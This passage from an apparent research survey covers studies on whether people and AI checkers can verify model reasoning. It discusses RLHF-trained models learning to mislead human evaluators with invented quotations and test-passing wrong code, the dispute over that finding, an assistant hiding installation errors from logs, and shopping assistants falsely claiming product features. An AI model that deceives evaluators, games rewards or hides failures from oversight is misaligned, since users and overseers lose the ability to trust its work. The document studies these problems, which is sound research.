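A more direct way to measure checkability is to put an error in a known place and see whether a reader finds it. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* uses this method to test the idea behind REMUL, that reasoning is legible if weaker models can continue it. A large model inserted wrong answers into the reasoning of 12 other models and carried them through to the end. Small monitor models then judged whether each piece of reasoning was correct.

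On competition mathematics, models whose reasoning was easier to continue were also easier to monitor. For one monitor, ease of continuation had a rank correlation of 0.90 with precision (the share of flagged solutions that were wrong) and 0.62 with recall (the share of wrong solutions that were flagged). On logic questions from law-school admission tests, the correlation with precision was 0.82, but there was no significant correlation with recall. On graduate-level science questions, the link with precision vanished after the researchers accounted for length, perhaps because small models don't know the necessary facts. These correlations are rough because they come from only about a dozen models, but they suggest that ease of continuation reasonably indicates how checkable reasoning is only when a reader can verify the steps from the text alone.

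*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test on people. It showed 125 students solutions to grade-school mathematics problems in one of four layouts. Students who saw plain text judged 73.5% of the solutions correctly, and those who saw the same steps as an interactive diagram judged 85.6% correctly. But nine of every ten solutions contained an error, so a student who rejected everything without reading it would have scored 90%, more than any group did. The differences between groups may therefore only reflect how suspicious each layout made students.

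The students also had to identify the wrong step, which is much harder to do through suspicion alone. The solutions had four to seven steps, so guessing would find the error at most a quarter of the time. Students located 66.1% of the errors in plain text and 85.2% in the diagram. The steps were the same in both formats, so this is good evidence that a clearer presentation can help people check. But each student saw only one correct solution, so the study can't show whether the diagram also led them to reject more correct work.

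In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) measured both. They asked 50 people to look for errors in solutions that a model had written in six formats. Here are the results for four of them:

| Format | People who liked it best | Correct solutions wrongly flagged | Planted errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
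| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A general template, then its application | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

More people preferred the format with a plan than any other, yet they missed or misplaced over 40% of its errors. Plain reasoning did best on both measures. The false-alarm rates rest on very few judgments, since each person looked for errors in only one problem per format. For instance, rates of 7.7% and 19.2% would be two and five out of 26, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap in locating errors is harder to attribute to chance. However, each person saw the same problem in all six formats, so some may have found an error by remembering an earlier version.

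Plain text came last in one study and first in the other, but the studies changed different things. Zhou and colleagues kept the steps and changed the layout, while Lim and colleagues had the model write a new solution for each format, so the wording, length and steps varied too. In the earlier study, students were most satisfied with the diagram, which also helped them most, but the favourite format in the later study was one of the worst for finding errors. Asking people which explanation they like therefore doesn't reliably show which one they can check.

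AI readers also have trouble with harder material. In a test from the 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, researchers changed a single detail in real mathematical proofs, such as "closed interval" to "open interval". Models found the change far less often in long proofs than in short ones. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in solutions to problems from the 2025 US Mathematical Olympiad, producing 48 proofs. Experts and AI models graded these from 0 to 7. The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is what chance would produce, and large disagreements count more than small ones. Agreement among the experts was 0.76. Agreement between the models and the experts was below 0.70 even when the models had a reference solution and a marking scheme, and at most 0.53 when they had neither.

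Much of the disagreement came from generous marking. With the reference solution and marking scheme, Gemini 3 Pro gave an average of 1.38 points too many and Kimi K2.5 gave 2.15 too many, although DeepSeek V4 Flash was slightly too strict. Most of these models had an acceptance bias, to use the term applied to human readers. Ospanov and colleagues reduced it by having a model argue for every possible grade before choosing one, which cut Gemini's excess to 0.34 points and raised its agreement with the experts from 0.45 to 0.63. The stronger models released since then may need this method less.

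Superficial clues can also reveal planted errors. *MedPhysBench* (2026), a set of tests on radiation doses and other medical calculations, includes one test in which every correct worksheet has 11 steps and every faulty one has 10. A reader who knew the usual length could reject the faulty worksheets without understanding any physics. Counting steps would expose only about 2% of the errors across the whole benchmark, but few researchers can rule out such clues entirely. Asking readers to locate the error is a partial safeguard.

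Most planted errors also differ from the ones that matter most for legibility training. A researcher who edits one step of a correct solution doesn't usually try dozens of edits to find the one that readers miss. Training a sneaky translator is very similar to that kind of search, because it rewards the wrong solutions that the verifier scores as most convincing. People who can find a swapped digit may do much worse on errors selected this way over eight rounds.

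## Training on human approval: a disputed finding that models learned to mislead

A sneaky translator writes convincing errors because its developers reward them. Training on human approval might unintentionally have the same effect, since an error that people overlook earns as much approval as a correct answer. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. After RLHF, their models were hardly any better at two tasks, but people approved more of the models' work and accepted far more of their wrong answers. The paper appeared in 2025 at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. Later that year, three other researchers argued that faults in the training had probably produced much of the result.

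### Correctness, approval and reward

The study depends on distinguishing correctness, human approval and training reward. An answer is correct if it matches the official one or, for a program, if it passes every test. An evaluator approves an answer if, within a time limit, they judge it more likely right than wrong. The training reward is an automatic score that stands in for approval. If only the reward rises, the model may just be exploiting the scoring software, as in the solution that gave Shawna's father's age in dollars. If approval also rises but correctness doesn't, the model has learned something that wins people's approval without making its answers more accurate.

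In the reading task, the model chose between the correct answer to a question about a long passage and the most tempting wrong one, then argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or somewhat under 4,000 words. Wen and colleagues trained Llama 2, a model with seven billion parameters, in two ways. One used a reward model built from people's judgments of arguments in this same task. The other used a general reward model built from Chatbot Arena data, which comes from a website where users compare answers from two chatbots.

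The 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, saw the passage, the question, both options and the model's argument. They had three minutes to decide which option was correct. Someone reading 240 words a minute could read about a fifth of the passage in that time. The researchers had hired 45 people and dropped those with very low accuracy, particularly anyone who simply agreed with the model. The remaining group should therefore have been harder to mislead than average.

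In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program solved a problem, and they could run it on their own test cases. Wen and colleagues didn't have enough human judgments to train a reward model for this task, so they designed a reward that imitated the evaluators. In a pilot study, people had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. The training reward was therefore 1 if a program passed the two easiest official tests and 0 otherwise, although a problem had 34 tests on average. The evaluators' verdicts correlated more strongly with this reward (0.59) than with true correctness (0.49).

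### More approval, mostly for wrong answers

The evaluators judged answers to 250 questions in each task, from the model before RLHF and the model after it, without knowing which was which. Nobody saw the same question twice. These are the results:

| Setup | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
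| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false acceptance rates cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they compare how convincing the two models' wrong answers to the same questions were. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

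Wen and colleagues don't give separate acceptance rates for correct answers, but the other figures allow an estimate. Every approval goes to either a correct or a wrong answer, and every error is either a correct answer rejected or a wrong answer accepted. It follows that

change in wrong answers approved = ½ × (change in approval + change in error rate − change in correctness)

With the general reward model, correctness fell by 1.8 points, so out of every 100 answers, evaluators approved ½ × (9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8) = 9.3 more wrong ones and only 0.1 more correct ones. If correctness in the programming task didn't change, the same calculation gives about 14 more wrong programs approved per 100 and no more correct ones.

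This is worse than the effect of rewrite A in the example of the 200 solutions. Rewrite A made readers accept more solutions, both right and wrong, but barely changed their discrimination, meaning their ability to tell the two apart. Here, almost all the additional answers people accepted were wrong, so discrimination must have fallen, which a general readiness to say "true" can't explain.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the rise in errors either. In the reading task, people used the full three minutes for both models. In the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for 71% of evaluators in one reading setup and 76% in the other, and for nine of the ten programmers. But ten people is a small sample, and the programming result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

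Wen and colleagues also trained models that were rewarded for correctness, and had people judge their answers to 160 of the questions. Those models got more answers right, and false acceptance rose much less. On the reading task, training did not reward the quality of the arguments, and evaluators found them unconvincing and often chose "unsure". This control shows that the problem came from something in the substitute for human approval, not from reinforcement learning as such.

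### What misled the evaluators

Wen and colleagues used the evaluators' written explanations of their decisions to work out what had gone wrong. Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained one did it more convincingly. On a question about what redirecting funds to open-access journals would achieve, the trained model chose the wrong option and supported it with an invented quotation full of figures, including billions of dollars a year for the British and American economies. The evaluator agreed and cited the statistics as the reason. In other cases, the model picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, which is harder to catch because the reader can find those words in the text.

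The arguments had also become more consistent. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, and evaluators noticed. After training, it defended one option throughout, and its reasoning errors were subtler. These cases fit well with the research on fluency and with Nguyen's worry that people stop investigating when an idea feels clear enough. A coherent argument with a statistic in it is easy to accept, particularly for someone who has read only a fifth of the passage.

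But RLHF made the programs harder to read. The trained model's incorrect programs had fewer helper functions (small named pieces that each do one job) and more tangled loops and conditions. If people accept what is easy to process, they should have become more suspicious of this code.

Evaluators could find the faulty part of a program that was neatly divided into parts, but they seem to have given up on reading programs that weren't and relied on their own tests instead. The trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five of these tests, while the earlier model's typically failed the first. In one problem, a clerk who starts with no cash sells 25-ruble tickets to a queue of people with notes of 25, 50 or 100 rubles, and the program must determine whether the clerk can always give change. An evaluator rejected the earlier model's program after spotting a line that looked likely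 to fail at the edge of the queue. The trained model's program had no such line and passed five tests that the evaluator wrote, even though it was wrong.

A model can become more convincing by being less legible, as long as it can pass the checks that remain. That shouldn't be very surprising here, because training rewarded the model for passing two easy tests, and the tests the evaluators wrote were also easy.

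Finally, the researchers tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. A similar detector had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code in response to a trigger. On the RLHF model it did little better than guessing. Perhaps this model had no internal sign of deceit because it was only making mistakes that training had happened to favour.

### The story that the reward model never saw

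Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to extend this research but ended up disputing it. They ran the original code for the reading task with the general reward model and got a similar result: reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models chose the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. Even the starting model that Wen and colleagues had released chose B for 88.5% of the questions.

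A possible explanation is in the code, which cut each story off after 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length, although Llama 2 can handle 4,096. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the full and shortened stories and asked whether the short version was still enough to answer the question. The answer was no for 88.6% of the training stories and 86.4% of the validation stories, so in most cases Llama 2 could only guess. It also had to give its answer before its reasons, so it was often arguing for an answer it had guessed.

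The second fault was that the reward model received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but not the story, so it couldn't tell a real quotation from an invented one. Chandna and colleagues argue that it could reward little except how convincing an argument sounded, and that anyone running RLHF in earnest would treat both faults as serious bugs. They also complain that the paper mentions neither fault. This is slightly unfair in the case of the missing story, because a table in the paper's appendix lists the reward model's inputs and the story isn't among them. But the same table omits the story from the inputs of the model in training, which did receive part of it, so readers could hardly have concluded that the reward model never saw the story.

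They then repaired the setup. They switched to Llama 3.1, a newer model with room for the full story, and gave that story to both the model in training and the reward model. They also had the model in training reason before it answered, and instructed the reward model to distrust quotations that didn't match the story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original experiment, it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

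To find out which repair mattered, Chandna and colleagues restored the shortened stories and the blind reward model but kept the newer model and the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full story accounts for most of the improvement. But the reward hacking, which they define as a rising reward with falling accuracy, did not return. This counts against their claim that the hacking was entirely due to the missing information, because it should then have returned with the faults. The newer model or the new instructions were enough to remove it, but Chandna and colleagues did not test those separately.

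Their definition is also rather narrow. The original drop in accuracy was only 1.8 points. The study was alarming because people approved more answers even though accuracy didn't improve, and a model whose accuracy stays at chance could also produce that result. Nobody showed people the new models' answers, so it isn't known whether the wrong ones became more convincing.

Chandna and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They reran one of the three setups, had little computing power and did not repeat the human study. They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, and they consider the risk plausible for future models. But they argue that this experiment provides little evidence of how often ordinary training has that effect, and that it probably exaggerates the size of the effect. They presented the critique at ICLR in 2026.

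### The reply

The original researchers replied, in a statement published with the critique, that the reward model's flaws were part of the design. Real people with little time can't check a long article against every argument either, they argue, and earlier experiments had also withheld the passage from judges. They add that widely used training software commonly cuts texts short, and that companies without the largest budgets may still have to do this. They also say they never told the models to deceive anyone, trained them on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded it, so the result was not intentional even though the models could exploit the reward.

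This is partly persuasive, since developers rarely know where their reward is weak, and training runs with unnoticed faults do happen in practice. But the comparison with hurried people is strained, because someone with three minutes and the passage on the screen can look up one suspicious quotation, while the reward model could never look up anything. Chandna and colleagues also point out that judges without the passage in the earlier experiments had other help, such as an opposing debater or a tool that verified quotations.

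The reply also calls the research a "model organism", the usual term for a model that researchers build with a known problem to study it. The paper, however, had claimed to show misleading behaviour arising from "standard, innocuous practices", and it criticised earlier studies for inducing such behaviour artificially. If the flaws were deliberate, the experiment is closer to those earlier studies than readers would have thought.

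The human results still hold despite the critique. Evaluators who could see the passage accepted 65% of one model's wrong answers, up from 41%. But the critique makes it doubtful that sensible RLHF produces such a model.

Both sides could also be right about the same model. Suppose that the repaired training raises accuracy from 49% to 72% but makes wrong answers as convincing as in the original study, so that false acceptance rises from 46.7% to 70.2%. Out of 100 answers, people would accept 24 wrong ones before training (46.7% of 51) and 20 afterwards (70.2% of 28). Users would be better off overall, even though they would be less likely to notice any particular mistake. Only another human study could show whether this happens.

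The critique doesn't fully explain why the control model, which Wen and colleagues rewarded for correct answers, improved at the reading task. If it worked from the same shortened stories, it must have been able to learn something from them, perhaps from questions that could be answered from the opening or from the wording of the options. The reward model's lack of access to the full story would then be the more serious fault. Giving the full story only to the model writing the answers, and then only to the reward model, would show which fault mattered more.

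### Weak tests in the programming task

The critique weakens the programming result much less. Chandna and colleagues found that the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens. A model might learn to write dense programs to fit that limit, which could explain some of the loss of readability. They did not rerun this task, and they wrote in their original post that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect.

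A later experiment gives a different reason for caution. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models on 250 programming tasks in two ways. One version was rewarded for passing the three or so tests that came with each task, and the other for passing about a hundred extra tests. The weaker tests did reward bad code. For the main model, Zhang confirmed bugs in nearly half of the programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones.

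Yet the damage to the model was too small to measure. On new tasks, the version trained on weak tests finished 0.2 percentage points behind the other, and the share of its rewards that went to such programs did not grow over 400 training steps. The model already made the same mistakes before training. Zhang concludes that training probably selected existing errors rather than teaching the model to exploit the tests.

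The two experiments differ in too many ways for one to refute the other. Wen and colleagues used larger models, harder problems and only the two easiest tests, and Zhang used no human judges. But a model trained against a weak check evidently doesn't always learn to get around it.

### When the checker can't see what would settle the question

On the reading task, at least, the two sides agree about the facts. The reward model could not see the story. In the example of the 200 solutions, turning a wrong solution into a right one raised its chance of approval by 70 percentage points with one rewrite and 35 with the other. In general,

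gain in approval from being right = H − F

If a checker has no information about which answer is right, H and F are equal and the gain is zero, however clever the checker is. Such a checker may still prefer a calm tone, a precise figure or a quotation, and would then reward answers for sounding right rather than for being right.

Few checkers have so little to go on. A question may contain clues, and a writer who has read the story may find true answers easier to argue for. A writer who has seen only the opening lacks that advantage, so the two faults in the reading task probably made each other worse.

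Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out the theory for evaluators who see only part of what a model does. Such evaluators can't rate what happened. They rate what they believe happened, given what they saw. RLHF then finds the behaviour that looks best, and for any sequence of events the overestimation error is

E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)

where G is the true value of what happened and G_obs is the value that the evaluator expects from the visible part. The underestimation error is the same with the two terms swapped.

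Their main example is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages from the log. Suppose a failed installation is 5 points worse for the user than not trying if the error is visible, and 6 points worse if it is hidden, because nobody knows to fix it. An evaluator who sees an empty log thinks there is a 20% chance that the assistant hid a failure and an 80% chance that it never tried, so the expected loss is 1.2 points. Hiding the error therefore gets a better rating than showing it, though it does more harm. With these invented numbers, showing the error gets the better rating only if the evaluator puts the chance of a hidden failure above five in six.

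Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. Too much suspicion causes the opposite problem, overjustification. If evaluators assume that work missing from the log wasn't done, the assistant learns to fill the log with details that nobody wants, which leaves the user somewhat worse off. They prove that, when events fully determine what the evaluator sees, RLHF must produce at least one of these faults whenever the behaviour that looks best isn't the best. The proof assumes unlimited feedback from evaluators who are consistent about their beliefs, so the results with real feedback could well be worse.

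This supports part of Wen and colleagues' reply, because evaluators normally have only partial information. Lang and colleagues note that people who rate ChatGPT's answers often haven't seen the web pages it used. Their results also suggest a partial remedy, a version of RLHF that accounts for what the evaluator can't see. It found the best behaviour in three of four toy cases, while ordinary RLHF found it in none. But it needed an exact model of what the evaluator would believe, which no developer has.

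### Letting people see the outcome

A shopping experiment better isolated the effect of the checker's missing information, because this time the writer usually had the facts. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to advise customers who wanted a product with a particular feature, such as an 8K screen. The assistant had a table of the products' features that the customer didn't have. During training, another language model played the customers and rated the advice. In one version it gave its rating at the end of the conversation, and in the other it did so after learning how a simulated purchase had turned out.

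The researchers then tested the assistants with 200 people, who rated them from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. True utility is −1 for a product without the required feature, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable product at the lowest price.

| Ratings used in training | First rating | Rating after the outcome | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
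| Given at once | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Given after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The initial ratings of the two assistants were almost identical. Customers could not tell which assistant was serving them badly, and those who used the first would, on average, have been better off buying nothing. A developer who looked only at immediate satisfaction would have had no reason to prefer the second.

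*Machine Bullshit* (2025), by Liang, Hu and colleagues, compares what AI assistants told customers before and after training on immediate ratings. Before training, one assistant claimed that a product had the desired feature in 87.5% of cases where it did and 11.8% of cases where it didn't. After training, the figures were 97.8% and 67.9%. If half of the products have the feature, a "yes" from the assistant would be correct 88% of the time before training but only 59% afterwards. When the assistant had no information about the feature, it claimed the product had it 84.5% of the time after training, up from 20.9%. As in the earlier example of polished statements, the cue becomes less informative because the assistant now gives it much more often, even when the feature is missing.

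When the researchers asked the assistant multiple-choice questions about the products, its answers suggested that it still had fairly accurate information but that its claims no longer reflected it. In the reading task, by contrast, the model mostly lacked the facts. Training on approval appears able to produce false claims in either situation, provided that the person or program giving the reward can't check them.

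The shop result may not generalise far. The customers in training were simulated, and disappointing news lowered the assistant's approval immediately while a false promise did not lower it until later, whereas real shops have returns and reviews. The remedy also needs an outcome that someone can observe or simulate reliably. This is easy for screen resolution, which can be looked up in a table, but much harder for medical or legal advice, where the result may take years to appear and may never show whether the advice was right.

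## AI judges and reward models: do automatic checkers reward style?

During training, other models usually replace human raters. Besides reward models, developers use AI judges, typically general chatbots that compare two answers and pick the better one. If these checkers give more weight to style than to substance, training will reward style even when no person reads the answers. OpenAI's small verifier could at first have scored solutions by their phrasing. Other automatic checkers also respond to style, though not always to the features that make text easy for people to read.

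### Changing the style but not the content

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattering agreement with the user, and vagueness. For each one, a language model rewrote answers to 100 questions to add the feature, then rewrote them again to remove it. Because both versions were rewrites, any side effects of rewriting should have appeared in both. Four reward models scored the two versions, three AI judges chose between them, and three people voted on each pair.

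The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs, compared with about half for random choices. Some disagreement is unavoidable, since people also disagree with each other. The rate varied a lot between features. The models preferred answers with lists 89.5% of the time, but most people preferred them too, and the two disagreed on only about 15% of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half. The AI judges chose the flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

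Fluency alone doesn't explain why the reward models favoured jargon more than people did. "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure" is much easier to read than a sentence about "hemodynamic homeostasis". A feature can raise a text's score without making the text easier to process if it was associated with approval in the training data.

These questions had no agreed right answer, so the results don't show whether style leads automatic checkers to accept errors. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five reward models, using questions with known answers. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%. All five models also scored the same wrong answer higher without the hedge, although the hedge would have warned a reader.

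Length biased an older reward model and several newer ones in opposite directions. The older model did no better than chance at choosing correct solutions to grade-school mathematics problems when the correct and incorrect solutions were similar in length. When the researchers padded the correct solutions from about 170 words to about 480, it usually chose them. Someone who tested it only on the padded solutions would have thought it could do mathematics. The newer models sometimes chose a shorter wrong solution over a wordy correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

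### Newer judges dislike padding

AI judges have changed in a similar way. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested seven of them, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They counted how many verdicts each change to the answers or their order reversed, beyond those that reversed when they sent the same prompt twice. Swapping the order reversed 37% of verdicts from GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21% from GPT-4o, the two older judges, but at most 6% from any of the five judges released in 2026. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, while the 2026 judges penalized it. Emotional language and invented citations affected the new judges as much as the old ones.

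Some of these reactions may be good judgment. In the padding and emotion tests, both answers were correct and the "better" one was only clearer, so a rambling or melodramatic rewrite may really have made it worse. However, human raters in *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) found that similar edits did not measurably change the quality of the answers. Fein and colleagues' length test avoids the problem because the short solution that beat the wordy one was wrong.

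An AI judge can prefer concise answers to padded ones and still prefer complete answers to incomplete ones. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three judge models preferred padded answers, Claude preferred shorter ones and GPT-4o was almost neutral. But when the researchers made the shorter answer incomplete by cutting it off, every judge chose the full answer at least 88% of the time.

Cheaper AI judges may bring back old biases. Typed decision models return a probability for each option without writing any text. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, they cost about a thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 chatbots, but the order of the answers swayed all eight typed models. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

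### How a mild preference becomes a strong one

A reward model that accurately predicts human ratings can pick up the raters' biases. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo told language models to answer either assertively or cautiously, asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors, and compared the results with their own careful marking of a sample. The crowdworkers missed errors in general, but missed more in assertive answers. They also reported more errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer. The researchers acknowledge that their own marking may not have been neutral. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality ratings (0.68), so a model trained on such ratings could easily learn to reward a confident tone.

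Bharadwaj and colleagues found smaller imbalances in 2,500 comparisons from their reward models' training data. When only one of the two answers had a list, people chose that answer 65.5% of the time. When only one had jargon, they chose that answer 54.4% of the time. Yet on the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's.

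Part of the exaggeration comes from counting which answer scores higher, however small the difference. In the usual formula for reward models, a 65.5% chance of winning corresponds to a score difference of ln(0.655 ÷ 0.345), or 0.64. A reward model that learns exactly this bonus for lists will always give the higher score to the answer with the list if two answers are otherwise equally good. That answer then wins 100% of the time instead of 65.5%.

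Training on the scores can then change how a model writes. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the model's original behaviour. With that penalty, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, set out, the ideal result of training is

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(reward ÷ β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model originally uses lists in 20% of its answers, β is 0.2, and lists have no other effect on the reward. A bonus of 0.64 multiplies the odds of a list by about 25, which raises the share to 86%. If β is 0.1, the share exceeds 99%. The people whose ratings produced the bonus would still have preferred the answer without a list about a third of the time.

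Hosking and colleagues saw hints of this in practice. Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, was more assertive than a rival model whose answers people rated equally good. But the two models differed in other ways, and the researchers call this evidence preliminary. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that there are still few comparable measurements of style for the newest models.

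### Correcting the reward model

One remedy is to add training examples in which the rejected answer has the unwanted style. Bharadwaj and colleagues started with pairs in which neither answer had the feature. They had GPT-4o add it to the answer people had rejected, kept the other answer as the preferred one, and trained the reward model further on these pairs. The model's average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length.

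The method made things worse for lists, where disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. People liked the lists, and the reward model had originally chosen them about as often as people did. In the new pairs, the style is always added to the losing answer, so the model learns to penalise the style rather than ignore it. Adding it equally often to winning answers might avoid this. GPT-4o also wrote the answers used in the tests, so some of the improvement may come from the reward model recognising GPT-4o's rewriting.

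Fein and colleagues instead edited the reward model's internal activity, the list of numbers h that it computes from an answer just before giving a score. They averaged these numbers over answers with a feature and over answers without it. The difference gives a direction p, scaled to length 1, which they then removed:

h_new = h − α(p · h)p

Here α controls how much of the feature is removed, and 1 removes all of it along that direction. For length, this reduced the gap between concise and wordy correct solutions without making the models less accurate on the concise ones. It didn't work for flattery, because the models became less likely to agree with users whether those users were right or wrong.

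Removing a reward model's preference for confidence can also remove useful information. Fein and colleagues labelled correct answers with low, medium or high confidence and checked which label each reward model preferred. Ideally, a model prefers high confidence on questions it can answer and low confidence on the others. For one model, removing the preference completely raised the correlation between preferred confidence and accuracy from 0.18 to 0.39. For another, it lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while removing half the preference left it almost unchanged. How much to remove therefore depends on how closely the cue tracks the truth in each model, which developers can find out only by testing against known answers.

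### Correcting the ranking

Developers can also leave the judge alone and adjust the results. AlpacaEval, a test in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed rival, has a length-controlled version. It estimates how often the model would win if both answers were equally long. Chatbot Arena's style control does something similar with votes from people, and adjusts for formatting such as headings, bold type and lists as well as length. The basic idea is a regression:

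log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + γ × (difference in style)

The regression estimates γ, the effect of style, from many comparisons, and the adjusted ranking uses only the strengths.

Suppose models A and B are compared 200 times. A writes the longer answer in 150 comparisons and wins 105 of them, or 70%. In the other 50, the answers are equally long and A wins 25. A's overall win rate is 65%, but its length-controlled win rate is 50% because, in the regression, length accounts for A's whole advantage. The coefficient γ for a longer answer is ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.85.

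That correction is fair if the extra length was padding, but if A won because it included a step that B left out, the correction takes away credit for something that helped readers check the answer. Likewise, students in Zhou and colleagues' experiment found more errors when the same steps appeared in a diagram, but a regression on formatting could treat that advantage as style. The adjustment also doesn't correct for features left out of the regression, such as a confident tone.

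Votes alone can't show whether a style helps readers, because a vote doesn't record whether the winning answer was right. Developers would have to test the style on answers already known to be correct or incorrect.

### When a length penalty makes a model overconfident

Removing the reward for one style can push a model towards another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a penalty for length:

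reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens ÷ 100)

They ran the training four times at each of three values of λ. These are the average results without the penalty and with the strongest one:

| Measure | No penalty (λ = 0) | Strongest penalty (λ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |
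| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than an incorrect one | 72% | 65% |

With the length penalty, the model became more confident as it became less accurate, and its confidence became a worse guide to which answers were right. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, so a developer who checked only that and answer length would have thought the penalty had worked. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, which reward models already score lower. That is plausible, but shorter answers may also have hurt accuracy in other ways, and the experiment used only one small model and one reward model.

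The same researchers reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in reward models or in the models trained on them. None reported enough to show that a correction had removed a bias without strengthening another. Testing the reward model on a fixed set of answers can't show this either, because a model trained with that reward model learns to write different answers. The researchers recommend training a model on the corrected reward, then checking its answers for accuracy, length, confidence and flattery.

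### Do language models show repetition effects?

Some language models give more weight to repeated claims. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models conflicting claims about invented people, places and organisations, so the models couldn't know which were right. The models generally favoured claims from governments and newspapers over those from individuals and social media users. Repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse that preference. Further training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%, while preserving at least 72.5% of the original preferences between sources.

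Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, ran an experiment closer to those on people. They told four small models to act as social media users and showed each one five short news feeds, with one statement appearing in every feed. The model then rated that statement and three new ones from 1 to 7 for truth, importance, interest or sentiment. The differences between repeated and new statements were:

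| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) | −0.26 |

Only Gemma showed a large increase that was strongest for truth. Qwen rated repeated statements higher on everything, which looks more like a general bias toward familiar material. The increases of about one point are larger than the 0.38 for people in *The Trajectory of Truth*, but the models were shown the statement five times instead of once. The earlier feeds also stayed in the models' context, so the experiment didn't depend on memory as human experiments do. The four small models differed so much that their results give little basis for predicting how the largest current models would behave.

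Extra text can make a model accept more false claims even if the text doesn't repeat them. In *Reading Too Much into Context*, Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) gave five models passages about everyday activities before asking them to accept or reject statements about wind energy. The passages raised acceptance of false statements by 14.22 percentage points more than acceptance of true ones. Part of that gap may arise because the models already accepted about 89% of the true statements, leaving little room for an increase. But a model that accepts more false claims after reading irrelevant text is still a less reliable checker, whether or not it has a human-like sense of familiarity.

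## Fluent explanations for wrong answers: what readers of AI text believe

People who ask an AI system a question usually get an explanation along with the answer, and often have no other way to check it. Scharrer and colleagues found that easy science texts persuade readers more than difficult ones, but did not compare correct claims with incorrect ones. Experiments on AI explanations usually make this comparison, and most show that explanations raise belief in wrong answers as well as correct ones, although in some tasks they also help readers catch errors.

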